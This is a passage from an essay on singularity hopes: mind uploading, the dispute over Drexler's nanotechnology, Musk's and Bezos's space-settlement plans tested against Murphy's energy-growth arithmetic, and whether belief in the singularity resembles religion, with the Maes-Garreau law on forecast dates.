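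Kurzweil replied to Spicer that much of what a neuron does only keeps it alive. He argued that if scientists understand how the hearing part of the brain transforms sound, they can reproduce the transformation without copying the cells. A 2004 study of a small circuit in crabs and lobsters supports him up to a point. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated 20 million versions of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. So a model may not need every detail to behave correctly. But this also means that scientists can't work out one animal's settings from its rhythm, and anyone who wants to survive as an upload would presumably want their own settings preserved.

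The computing power required to simulate a human brain depends greatly on the level of detail needed. In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which the fastest supercomputers can already do. Keeping track of the brain's proteins would take about 10²⁶, a hundred million times as many.

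Brain scanning has also progressed far more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He wrote in 2005 that the resolution of scans of living brains was doubling every year, but according to Becker it was not noticeably better in 2024 than in 2000. Kurzweil now suggests testing new scanners on simulated brains, but Becker points out that nobody could build those simulations without the scanners.

The easiest way to find out who is right is to experiment on the worm. Scientists could train an individual worm, preserve and map it, and then try to build a model that behaves as that worm would have, including what it had learned. If this worked from the connectome alone, Jones's objection would be much weaker. If it worked only after they added detailed molecular data, he would be right about what a human upload needs. No one has yet done this with a worm, and success wouldn't mean that a human upload was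 close.

### Drexler's machines

Cryonics and uploading both depend on Drexler's molecular nanotechnology. Its most famous critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped molecule of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine would have to grip every atom involved in a chemical reaction to control it, and that its fingers would be too fat to fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

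Drexler answered in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes in living cells build proteins without gripping each atom, and he argued that a machine would likewise only have to bring a reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where nobody could make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would use mechanical arms, not enzymes. Smalley thought pushing two molecules together would hardly ever produce the intended reaction, and ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

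Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. In the same year, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom off a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed one atom per second would need about 1.6 million billion years to build it. Drexler's proposal would therefore require vast numbers of machines, which in practice means machines that build more machines.

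Jones set out more detailed objections in "Six Challenges for Molecular Nanotechnology". The surfaces of very small pieces of a crystal such as diamond may rearrange, so a tiny gear might not keep its designed shape. Heat makes everything at this scale shake, which is a problem for parts that have to fit exactly. Such parts also have a lot of surface for their size, so friction could waste a lot of energy. Drexler's machines need a perfectly clean interior, yet must take in raw materials from a dirty environment. Jones also saw no detailed design for a motor, and no clear way to get from today's tools to the first machine.

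Jones doesn't claim any of this is impossible. In Soft Machines, he credits Drexler with seeing early that living cells prove complex molecular machines can exist, and calls him "interestingly wrong". But he finds close to no progress towards Drexler's version since 2005. Josh Hall, another advocate of the idea, blames a hostile scientific establishment and says a billion dollars a year for ten years would have been enough. Jones thinks the American establishment did treat Drexler unfairly, but that somebody in Europe or Asia would have paid such a small sum if it could have bought so powerful a technology.

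Progress has come instead from Jones's side of the argument, through machinery that resembles biology. Chemists can fold DNA into almost any small shape, and biologists use AI to design proteins that no living thing has made, including some that fit together like an axle and a wheel. These structures work in water and withstand the shaking that would disrupt Drexler's gears. They might one day help build machines from harder materials, which is the route Drexler himself came to favour.

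To revive Drexler's original plan, a laboratory would have to use mechanical positioning to build a solid part of several thousand atoms, show that it kept its shape at room temperature, and make many more with few errors. It would then need a machine that could make working copies of its own parts. Until a laboratory can at least make the first parts reliably, forecasts that rely on nanobots in the blood by a particular year have very little evidence to support them.

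## Whether growth can continue in space

Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos both want huge numbers of people to live away from Earth, but for different reasons. Musk wants humanity to survive a disaster on Earth. In a post quoted in *SpaceX will start launching Starships to Mars in 2026, Elon Musk says*, he wrote that living on more than one planet would "vastly increase the probable lifespan of consciousness". His company, SpaceX, made the same case to investors in the prospectus it filed on 20 May 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* (2026), the prospectus called life on one planet "a single point of failure" that carries existential risk "with a probability of one". Taken literally, this is true, because the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. An asteroid or a war could ruin Earth much sooner, and a self-sufficient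 second world would survive.

Bezos, who founded the rocket company Blue Origin, wants humanity to have room to grow. He thinks people can defend Earth, but that staying here would eventually mean "stasis", as GeekWire quotes him. He argues that lives have improved largely because people use more and more energy, and that the planet can supply only so much. In 2019 he called this "just arithmetic", according to Dezeen's *Jeff Bezos unveils Blue Moon lander*. He doesn't expect efficiency to help. Inverse's *Blue Origin's Jeff Bezos Details His Radical Vision for Colonies in Space* gives his example of artificial light. In 1800 people had to work 84 hours for an hour of light, and now they work 1.5 seconds for it, so they use more.

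Bezos considers planets too small, so he wants to build O'Neill's rotating habitats near Earth. He thinks the solar system has room for a trillion people, including a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. The Space Review quotes his promise that in space, "for all practical purposes, we have unlimited resources".

### From Mars to the Moon

For most of its history, SpaceX planned to make Mars humanity's second world. Quillette (2025) traces the company's plan to Mars Direct, which the engineer Robert Zubrin proposed in 1990. Zubrin wanted to send an empty return ship first and have it make fuel from the Martian atmosphere before any crew left Earth. In *Musk on Mars*, mceglowski describes a SpaceX version in which the first people to arrive would work on the plant that could make fuel for their trip home.

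Musk's dates for reaching Mars have slipped repeatedly. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*, he suggested in 2016 that SpaceX could land on Mars by 2018, and later said 2022. In 2025 he was aiming to send five uncrewed ships in 2026. DW gives 2030 as the latest date for the first uncrewed voyages.

On 8 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had already turned to building a "self-growing city on the Moon". He thought this might take less than ten years, against more than twenty for Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, while the six-month trip to Mars is possible only every 26 months. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* points out that the Moon was always easier to reach. The change was that SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company and applied to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. Musk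 wants factories on the Moon to build more of these satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver to send them into deep space. Zubrin called the switch "a huge mistake", partly because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city.

Mars remains SpaceX's official goal. The company told investors that the Moon would be a stepping stone to Mars, and wrote of a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" in a passage that newscontroller (2026) reposted. Condon (2026) reports in *‘We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs’* that part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. In describing this condition, Condon doesn't say whether the colony must be able to survive without Earth, as it would need to do to serve as insurance against a catastrophe here.

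SpaceX has made real progress with Starship, the giant reusable rocket meant to do all this. It first reached orbit in autumn 2026. On 14 November, the launch tower caught a returning upper stage in its mechanical arms for the first time, though the booster had come down in the sea the previous day after a low-fuel alarm. Wall (2026), in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, notes that SpaceX still hasn't shown it can refly either part quickly. Starship also has to refuel in space before it can go far. According to Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, nobody yet knows how many refuelling flights NASA's Artemis IV Moon mission would need.

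Blue Origin is further behind. Its New Glenn rocket first reached orbit in January 2025, but a New Glenn exploded in May 2026 and damaged the launch site. NASA then wanted another rocket to carry the company's first Moon lander, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) reports that the company aims to fly the rocket again in January 2027. Blue Origin has not built any part of the kind of space habitat Bezos describes.

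### What a Mars city would need

Becker writes that Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". The fullest case for caution is *A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, who began their research as enthusiasts and became much more doubtful.

Mars has no global magnetic field and very little air, so people on the surface would receive about 0.67 millisieverts of radiation a day, roughly 100 times the natural dose on Earth. NASA limits astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career. A six-month journey at 1.8 millisieverts a day would use up about 320 of that, and an astronaut would reach the limit after little more than a year unshielded on the surface. A few metres of soil overhead would block most of the radiation, so settlers would have to live largely underground.

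Without hard exercise, astronauts in weightlessness lose about 1% of the bone in their hips each month. Nobody knows whether gravity on Mars, which is 38% of Earth's, would prevent this, because the longest anyone has spent in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon. The Weinersmiths worry most about reproduction. When they wrote, no mammal had gone from conception to birth in space, and a settlement can't sustain its population without newcomers unless it can raise healthy children.

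Martian soil contains about 0.5% perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid. Settlers would have to wash them out before growing food, a process that uses water and energy but is well understood. Keeping the air breathable in a sealed habitat is harder. In 1991 eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a set of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% before managers pumped more in from outside, which nobody could do for settlers on Mars.

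A settler on Mars who needs a spare part just after a launch window closes would wait more than two years for it. Musk has talked of 100 passengers per ship and a million tonnes of cargo. At 100 tonnes per cargo ship, moving a city of a million people and that cargo would take 20,000 voyages. If every ship also needed ten refuelling flights, the total would be 220,000 launches. Starship has flown 15 times since 2023, but Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030. At that rate, the 220,000 launches would take 22 years.

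In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people might be enough to survive on Mars. The novelist Charles Stross had earlier estimated that maintaining today's technology would take at least about 100 million. The estimates differ because Salotti counted the hours of work a small group needs to stay alive by fairly simple means, while Stross counted everyone whose work goes into making things like computer chips and modern drugs. A Mars city would be closer to Stross's case, since its people would die if they couldn't replace the machines that make their air. Capable robots could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but nobody can say by how much.

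### Very hard or impossible

Zubrin thinks critics exaggerate the dangers. He likes to say that a crew of smokers sent to Mars without tobacco would lower their risk of cancer. That is a fair reply for a mission of two or three years, but not for a child who has to grow up there. His argument about supplies is stronger, because Mars has water ice, carbon and nitrogen. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. It produced only 122 grams, enough for one person for about three and a half hours, but it showed that the chemistry works. Zubrin also expects a shortage of workers to make settlers inventive, so that they could pay for imports by licensing their inventions on Earth, though it's hard to see why a company wouldn't hire the same inventors here.

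A reviewer of *More Everything Forever* accepted most of Becker's list of hazards but accused him of confusing what people can't do now with what they can never do. The reviewer suggested that building a city on Mars today may be like trying to build a modern fighter jet in 1925. This is a good objection, because no law of physics forbids underground homes, washed soil or recycled air. Only gravity might be a real barrier, because settlers can't change it, although they could spend part of each day in a large centrifuge. Researchers could learn much more by raising several generations of mice in an orbiting centrifuge set to 38% of Earth's gravity. If the mice stayed healthy, the case for Mars would be much stronger.

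The Weinersmiths would delay space settlement rather than rule it out. They would first spend decades on research into reproduction, sealed ecosystems and space law, and then send a large group at once. Their argument is a much stronger objection to Musk's timetable than to settling Mars at all.

Bezos's habitats avoid the gravity problem, since their builders could choose how fast they spin, but they would need a great deal of material. A 1975 NASA study designed one for 10,000 people that needed about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it to block radiation. That is 1,000 tonnes for each resident, or ten full Starship loads. O'Neill therefore planned to launch material from the Moon with a mass driver. Becker blames the mass driver for the failure of O'Neill's plans. His reviewer replies that nobody has built one at full scale, and instead blames the cost of the whole scheme and a Space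 Shuttle that never became cheap to fly. A trillion people would need a million habitats, even if each held a million people.

### Growth at 2.3% a year

Bezos's "arithmetic" resembles a calculation by Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who drew the opposite conclusion. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Murphy noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3% because energy use then rises tenfold each century, which keeps the sums easy. People now use about 19 terawatts, so after t years they would use, in terawatts:

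E = 19 × 10^(t/100)

Almost all of this energy ends up as heat. Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. It absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and its surface averages 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If nothing else changes, people's waste heat would raise the average, in kelvin, to:

T = 288 × (1 + E/122,000)^(1/4)

The extra warming is only about 1 °C after 200 years, but nearly 11 °C after 300. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that warming of 11 or 12 °C would at times bring lethal heat to the places where most people now live. After about 400 years the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water. Cleaner energy doesn't prevent this, because even fusion plants give off heat. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since the sunlight was arriving anyway,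 but the supply of sunlight is limited.

The table gives the date of each limit at 2.3% growth, and at 1% for comparison.

| Limit | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Demand exceeds what solar panels on all the world's land could supply | 260 | 590 |
| Waste heat makes most inhabited places deadly at times | 300 | 700 |
| Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 400 | 920 |
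| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 410 | 940 |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 1,330 | 3,080 |
| Demand equals the output of 100 billion Suns, roughly a galaxy | 2,430 | 5,620 |

Murphy's results, reported by UC San Diego Today, are about the same, with energy use matching the sunlight that reaches Earth after 400 years and the Sun's total output after 1,300. Distance also rules out the last row. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could reach most of those stars in time, even at the speed of light.

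Energy use can't grow at any fixed percentage forever, on Earth or in space. Bezos is right that moving industry into space would keep its waste heat off Earth, provided people didn't beam the energy back down. But the Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and growth at 2.3% a year would use up that margin in just over 900 years. The trillion people he envisions would allow for much less growth. At today's average use per person, they would need about 120 times as much energy as the world uses now, a level that the same growth rate would reach in 210 years. A trillion people would then face the choice between growth and "stasis" again.

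The same arithmetic applies to Musk's plans. He has suggested that lunar factories could launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year, and calls SpaceX's satellite plan a first step towards a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, one that uses its star's full power. Reaching that point would take 380 billion years at a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, which is roughly 50 times the power humanity uses now. Getting there sooner would require the factories to keep multiplying, and they would then reach the limit of the Sun's power within centuries.

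This does not mean that growth has to stop soon. Murphy admits that the assumption of steady growth is "deeply flawed", and uses it to show where it leads. He estimates that solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 7,000 terawatts, some 370 times present use. Panels on a small fraction of that land would support a much richer world. Energy use may also level off by itself. Americans used about as much energy in 2024 as in 2000, although their economy had grown by about two-thirds. The move of some factories abroad explains only part of this change, so Bezos's claim that efficiency always leads to more energy use is too strong.

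Murphy doubts that the economy could keep growing for long after energy use stopped growing. If it did, he argues, energy would become such a small part of the economy that one person could buy all of it, which is absurd. He presents this as a dinner conversation in which an economist concedes nearly everything, and the economist Noah Smith makes fun of the one-sided debate on his blog, Noahpinion. But a small share of the economy can still be impossible for one person to buy up. Farming makes up only about 1% of the American economy, yet nobody could buy all the food for 1% of the nation's income, because trying to do so would make the price soar. Even something essential can take up a small share of spending while it is plentiful. Better medicine, software or music can therefore keep economic value growing for a long time while energy use stays flat. It is unclear whether that growth could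 continue forever, since people have limited time to enjoy what the economy produces.

### Mars or a shelter

The case for settling Mars as insurance against extinction doesn't depend on endless growth. A Mars city would protect humanity only in a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, including people in shelters, but spared Mars, and very few disasters would do that. Becker points out that some mammals survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that even that day Earth was a better place to live than Mars. It still had air, water and a magnetic field. After a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, people with enough stored food could wait underground or on a remote island, and eventually come out to a damaged planet with breathable air.

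Mars has an advantage in a pandemic because the six-month journey works as a quarantine, but an isolated island can also close its ports. Distance may not help at all against a hostile superintelligence. When Musk told Demis Hassabis that Mars would be a refuge if AI went wrong, Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of a disaster that would kill everyone if nobody prepared. Shelters that saved humanity in nine out of ten such disasters would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000. Even a perfect Mars city could remove only that remaining risk, a ninth of what the shelters had removed, and would cost vastly more. These numbers are invented, and shelters might do worse. The philosopher Nick Beckstead concluded in 2015 that extra shelters would matter in only a few scenarios, partly because submarines, bunkers and isolated peoples already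 provide some protection, but his conclusion also weakens the case for Mars.

Until the city can make everything it needs, the loss of Earth would eventually kill the settlers too. Settling space could also add to the danger. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warned in *Dark Skies* (2020) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The Weinersmiths fear that nations will fight over the best sites.

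Musk is right that shelters on Earth won't be enough over hundreds of millions of years, and that people will have to leave if they want to outlive the planet. For this century, the best investment may be a sealed shelter on Earth that can feed a few thousand people and recycle their air for decades. It would offer protection long before a Mars city could, and its builders would learn how to keep people alive in one.

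## Whether the belief is a religion, and whether that would count against it

People who expect to leave Earth, defeat death and meet a superior mind sound religious to many others. In August 2026, the writer Geoff Shullenberger updated the comparison in an essay for *The Washington Post*. In September, Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asked why people were betting the economy and democracy on "cult-like beliefs". In October, Sammons (2026), in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, called the movement a new religion and "an ape of Catholicism".

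Some of these critics make the belief sound more religious than it is. Maréchal describes AGI and superintelligence as "omniscient and omnipotent" beings, but the usual definitions don't require a machine to know everything or be able to do anything. Horgan (2025) titled his piece *The Singularity Cult*, but cults don't usually invite critics to speak, and he recalls debating Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he was the token sceptic.

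Critics who call the belief a religion may mean that its ideas descend from Christian ones, that it does for believers what religion does for other people, or that believers hold it without regard to evidence. Only the last would be a good reason to distrust the believers' forecasts.

### Four books on the likeness

In *Science as Salvation* (1992), the British philosopher Mary Midgley looked at the closing chapters of science books, where otherwise careful writers turn to the destiny of the universe. Bernal's vision of brains in machines was an early example. Later, the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated how intelligent life might survive forever as the universe cooled, and John Barrow and Frank Tipler imagined life taking control of all matter and storing an infinite amount of information. Midgley objected that these myths encouraged contempt for the body and for ordinary life, and that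 readers took them for results of science. She did not object to myths as such, because she thought everyone needs some large picture of the world and their place in it.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble, the historian of automation whom Watters cites, traced such hopes to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena suggested that the practical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Samuel Loncar, in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, summarises the idea as using technology to reverse the effects of the Fall. Noble followed it through medieval monks, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, AI and space travel. He found many devout Christians in the American space programme, and the crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the moon. But devout people also work in secular fields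 such as banking, so their presence in the space programme does not show that it was a religious project.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups of writers felt out of place in the present world, expected a new one soon, and looked forward to living there in better bodies. The modern writers relied on evolution, rather than God, to guarantee that the new world would come.

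The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at a Bible college, lost her faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's books. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she describes realising that her new hopes closely resembled the ones she had given up. Arguments about whether an upload would be the same person also repeat early Christian arguments about resurrection. In the third century the theologian Origen compared the body to a river, because its material is always changing, and thought that the body's form would survive. Kurzweil has compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks.

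### How far the likeness goes

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) sums up the technological dream as one in which technology repairs a broken world, a dying body and a confined mind. The dream's gloomier form also has a religious counterpart. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* presents Kurzweil as a prophet of immortality and Yudkowsky as one of those who fear the day of judgment. In RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres describes people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up as members of one faith, in a "clash of eschatologies" (beliefs about how the world will end).

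| | Christian apocalypse | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| The present | Sin has spoiled the world | Bodies age and minds have narrow limits |
| The break | Christ returns, perhaps soon | Machines surpass people, perhaps soon |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that never decay | Medicine, nanobots or uploading replace mortal bodies |
| The saved | The faithful | People who live long enough, or merge with machines |
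| The damned | Sinners, who go to hell | Everyone, if AI kills humanity |

This comparison understates the difference between the two. Writers of apocalypses generally thought the world was getting worse and that only God could save it, whereas Kurzweil thinks it has been getting better for centuries and will keep improving.

The Last Judgment and the singularity differ even more in their cause. Christians expect God to bring about the Last Judgment, whereas people would have to build the machines that bring about a singularity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to postpone superintelligence by restricting computer chips. For the same reason, facts about chips, money and laws are evidence about whether and when a singularity will come.

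Christians also expect everyone who has ever died to rise again. Medicine can save only the living, and cryonics could at best save people whose brains were preserved in time. Fedorov is the main exception, because he wanted science to resurrect all the dead.

The likeness to religion is weakest on salvation and damnation. At the Last Judgment, God separates people according to their faith or the way they lived. A drug against ageing would work however its users had lived, and a hostile superintelligence would kill its opponents and its builders alike. The closest thing to hell is Roko's Basilisk, which Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* lists among the movement's threats of damnation. In this thought experiment, posted on *LessWrong* in 2010, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted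 the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. The parallel is striking, but hardly any forecast of a singularity depends on it.

### Whether progress is secularised faith

Some of these ideas have religious ancestors. Besides Fedorov, there was the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point". Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was his friend and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. Tipler later borrowed the name "Omega Point" for his own theory. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is about machines that design machines, and someone who had never heard of Christianity could follow it.

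The philosopher Karl Löwith argued more broadly in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern faith in progress is Christian hope transferred to this world. In his account, the ancient Greeks mostly saw history as a cycle, and Jews and Christians gave it a direction and a goal, which was salvation. Modern thinkers such as Marx gave up God but kept the goal. Löwith thought that giving up God left the belief in progress without support, because nothing that happens within history can prove that history as a whole is heading somewhere.

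Hans Blumenberg answered him in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization* explains that he was attacking a formula inspired by the jurist Carl Schmitt, according to which every significant modern concept is a theological one in secular form. Blumenberg noticed that people used this formula to run modernity down, as if it were living on stolen goods. He made three main points against it:

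- Someone who alleges a theft has to identify the stolen property. Löwith had shown that two ideas were alike, but not that one had turned into the other.
- The ideas differ in substance. Christians expect God to break into history from outside, while believers in progress expect more of what is already going on inside it.
- Progress has its own origins. Astronomers learned that they could correct and add to observations made centuries before, and seventeenth-century writers argued that modern authors could equal or surpass the ancients.

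Blumenberg had his own explanation for the likeness, which he called reoccupation. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When they stopped accepting its answer, they still felt they had to answer the question, so they stretched a modest idea of progress into a new one.

*Secularization, a valid category?* suggests that Blumenberg and Löwith were partly talking past each other. Blumenberg was explaining what historically caused the idea of progress, while Löwith was asking why anyone would think history has a goal at all. That seems right, and Kurzweil's work shows why both questions matter. His chart of computing costs shows progress in Blumenberg's modest sense, which doesn't depend on theology. But Kurzweil also expects intelligence to spread through the cosmos until the universe "wakes up". That is a claim about the purpose of everything, which no chart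 of computing costs could settle. Blumenberg's account therefore defends Kurzweil's forecasts about machines better than his story about the universe.

Believers can also reply that resembling a religious idea doesn't make a belief false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation, and in 1951 Pope Pius XII welcomed it for much the same reason. Neither reaction had any bearing on whether it was true. Most astronomers accepted the theory after 1965, when radio engineers reported a faint glow left over from the hot early universe. Similarly, whether a scan could capture a mind doesn't depend on O'Gieblyn's comparison with the resurrection.

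### Whether it does the work of religion

Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison with religion himself, although he wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that being a singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". In an imagined conversation with Bill Gates in the same book, he agreed that people need a new religion, since a principal role of the old ones had been to rationalise death.

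The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's driverless cars, registered a church called Way of the Future for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it at the end of 2020 and announced a revival three years later. The rationalists who meet each December for a Secular Solstice, with songs and speeches in a darkened room, are more typical, as are the effective altruists who pledge a tenth of their income. These customs give people company, moral guidance and a sense of purpose, as a church would, but a trade union or a political party can do the same. Many engineers and investors who expect AGI soon have no such customs.

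The belief doesn't seem to meet every need that religion does, since some people in Silicon Valley are still looking for religion elsewhere. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that ordinary technology workers are turning to Christianity, partly for answers to questions that AI has raised. In the same article, Geraci says people are going back to church to separate the human from the machine. In TaxProf Blog's *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, says people there don't mean it literally when they talk of building God. She is an agnostic who has begun to pray, and she says her work "made the search urgent".

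The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) warns people who look to AI for meaning that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but couldn't speak. On this view, people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and so become slaves to their own work.

The following year, a Vatican advisory body, the International Theological Commission, addressed transhumanism directly. Its *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) calls the movement's quest for immortality in this world "both naive and arrogant", and warns of a "virtual God" that promises to save people through technology. It also compares the movement to Gnosticism, an ancient family of religions that sought to free the spirit from the body. The comparison fits people who hope to upload their minds much better than it fits de Grey, who wants to keep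 his body in good repair.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), was released on 25 May and concerns "safeguarding the human person" in an age of AI. According to Colsy (2026), the speakers at its presentation included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, so the Church is evidently willing to talk to AI developers as well as warn them.

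Catholic and atheist critics both liken transhumanism to religion, but for opposite reasons. Catholics think people are right to want eternal life but are looking for it in the wrong place. Atheists such as Becker think the promise of eternal life was false to begin with. The charge of idolatry can persuade only someone who already believes in God, while the atheist objection holds only if transhumanism's promise is as badly supported as religion's. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association regard the likeness as a point in transhumanism's favour.

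### Whether fear of death sets the dates

The dates people predict are a better test of whether wishes drive the belief. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds. She compared them with the years in which the forecasters, all men, would turn seventy, and found that the dates matched rather well. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar pattern, which Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to this law, people predict that a technology they long for will arrive at about the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it.

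The careers already described give mixed support.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | His age then | His age at the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | 49 | 84 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, 2005–2030 | 49 | 61–86 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | 17 | 42 |
| de Grey, 2004 | First treatments in 25 to 100 years | 41 | 66–141 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | 57 | 97 |
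| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 | 44 | 134 |

Good's forecast fits the pattern of predicting a singularity just in time to save the forecaster, and Kurzweil's fits if his pills keep him alive until then. Yudkowsky's date was far earlier than he needed, and Chalmers's was far too late to save him. Six well-known men can't confirm or refute the pattern, partly because the public pays more attention to forecasts it may live to see.

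Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran a proper test in their 2012 paper "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To". They used 257 predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, which Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For each one, they compared the number of years until that date with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy.

If fear of death influences the forecasts enough to determine the date, a 30-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years and a 70-year-old in only about ten. If it doesn't, young and old forecasters should give similar waiting times. A 55-year-old who says "25 years" fits both explanations, so anecdotes about middle-aged men are unreliable evidence here. Armstrong and Sotala found no clustering of predicted dates around the ends of the forecasters' expected lives.

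They did find that more than a third of the forecasters, whenever they were writing, placed AI between 15 and 25 years away. That is near enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to check soon. Experts' predictions also looked much like those of amateurs and like older predictions that had already failed. The study is therefore evidence against one bias in the forecasts, but it gives no reason to trust the forecasters.

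Armstrong and Sotala's count also doesn't quite test what Maes noticed, because she asked about uploading, which would save the forecaster from death, while they counted predictions of AI, which might not. Longevity forecasts are a better place to look for the effect. In 2009 Kurzweil expected to reach longevity escape velocity at 76, and he now expects to reach it at 84. Both are about the age a hopeful man who takes care of himself might expect to reach. But optimism alone would produce the same dates, and nobody seems to have tested a large collection of longevity forecasts.

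Fear of death also can't explain why people who expect AI to kill them predict that it will do so soon. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky have good reason to hope the danger is remote, but they think it is close.

### What believers do when a date passes

The Immanent Frame compares today's excitement about AI to the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals so intense that part of New York State became known as the "Burned-Over District". In the same period William Miller, a New York farmer, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When he didn't, Miller's followers settled on 22 October 1844. When that date also passed, many of them gave up the belief. Miller admitted he had been wrong about the date but still expected Christ soon. Another group, which became the Seventh-day Adventists, decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken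 place in heaven, where nobody could observe it.

Believers in the singularity say that their belief differs from a religion because their forecasts can fail. But Miller's religious forecast plainly failed, so setting a date isn't enough to distinguish a belief from a religion. The difference depends on how people respond when the date passes. Engineers move dates all the time, so moving one doesn't prove faith, but a missed date should make believers less confident in the reasoning behind it.

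Suppose someone thinks Kurzweil's theory of progress has a 50% chance of being right. They also think human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if the theory is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the AI doesn't arrive by then, their confidence in the theory should fall from 50% to 20%. Someone who names a new date and is as sure as before has learned nothing from the miss. Before the date passes, believers can also write down what would count as human-level AI and let somebody else judge it, as Armstrong did with Kurzweil's older predictions.

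The solution to watch for is the Adventists', which was to keep the date and change the event that was supposed to happen on it. A company could do the same for Kurzweil's prediction by announcing AGI in 2029 under one of the weaker definitions that Jones complains about. Altman's remark that the singularity is already here comes close to this, because he gave no test that could prove him wrong.

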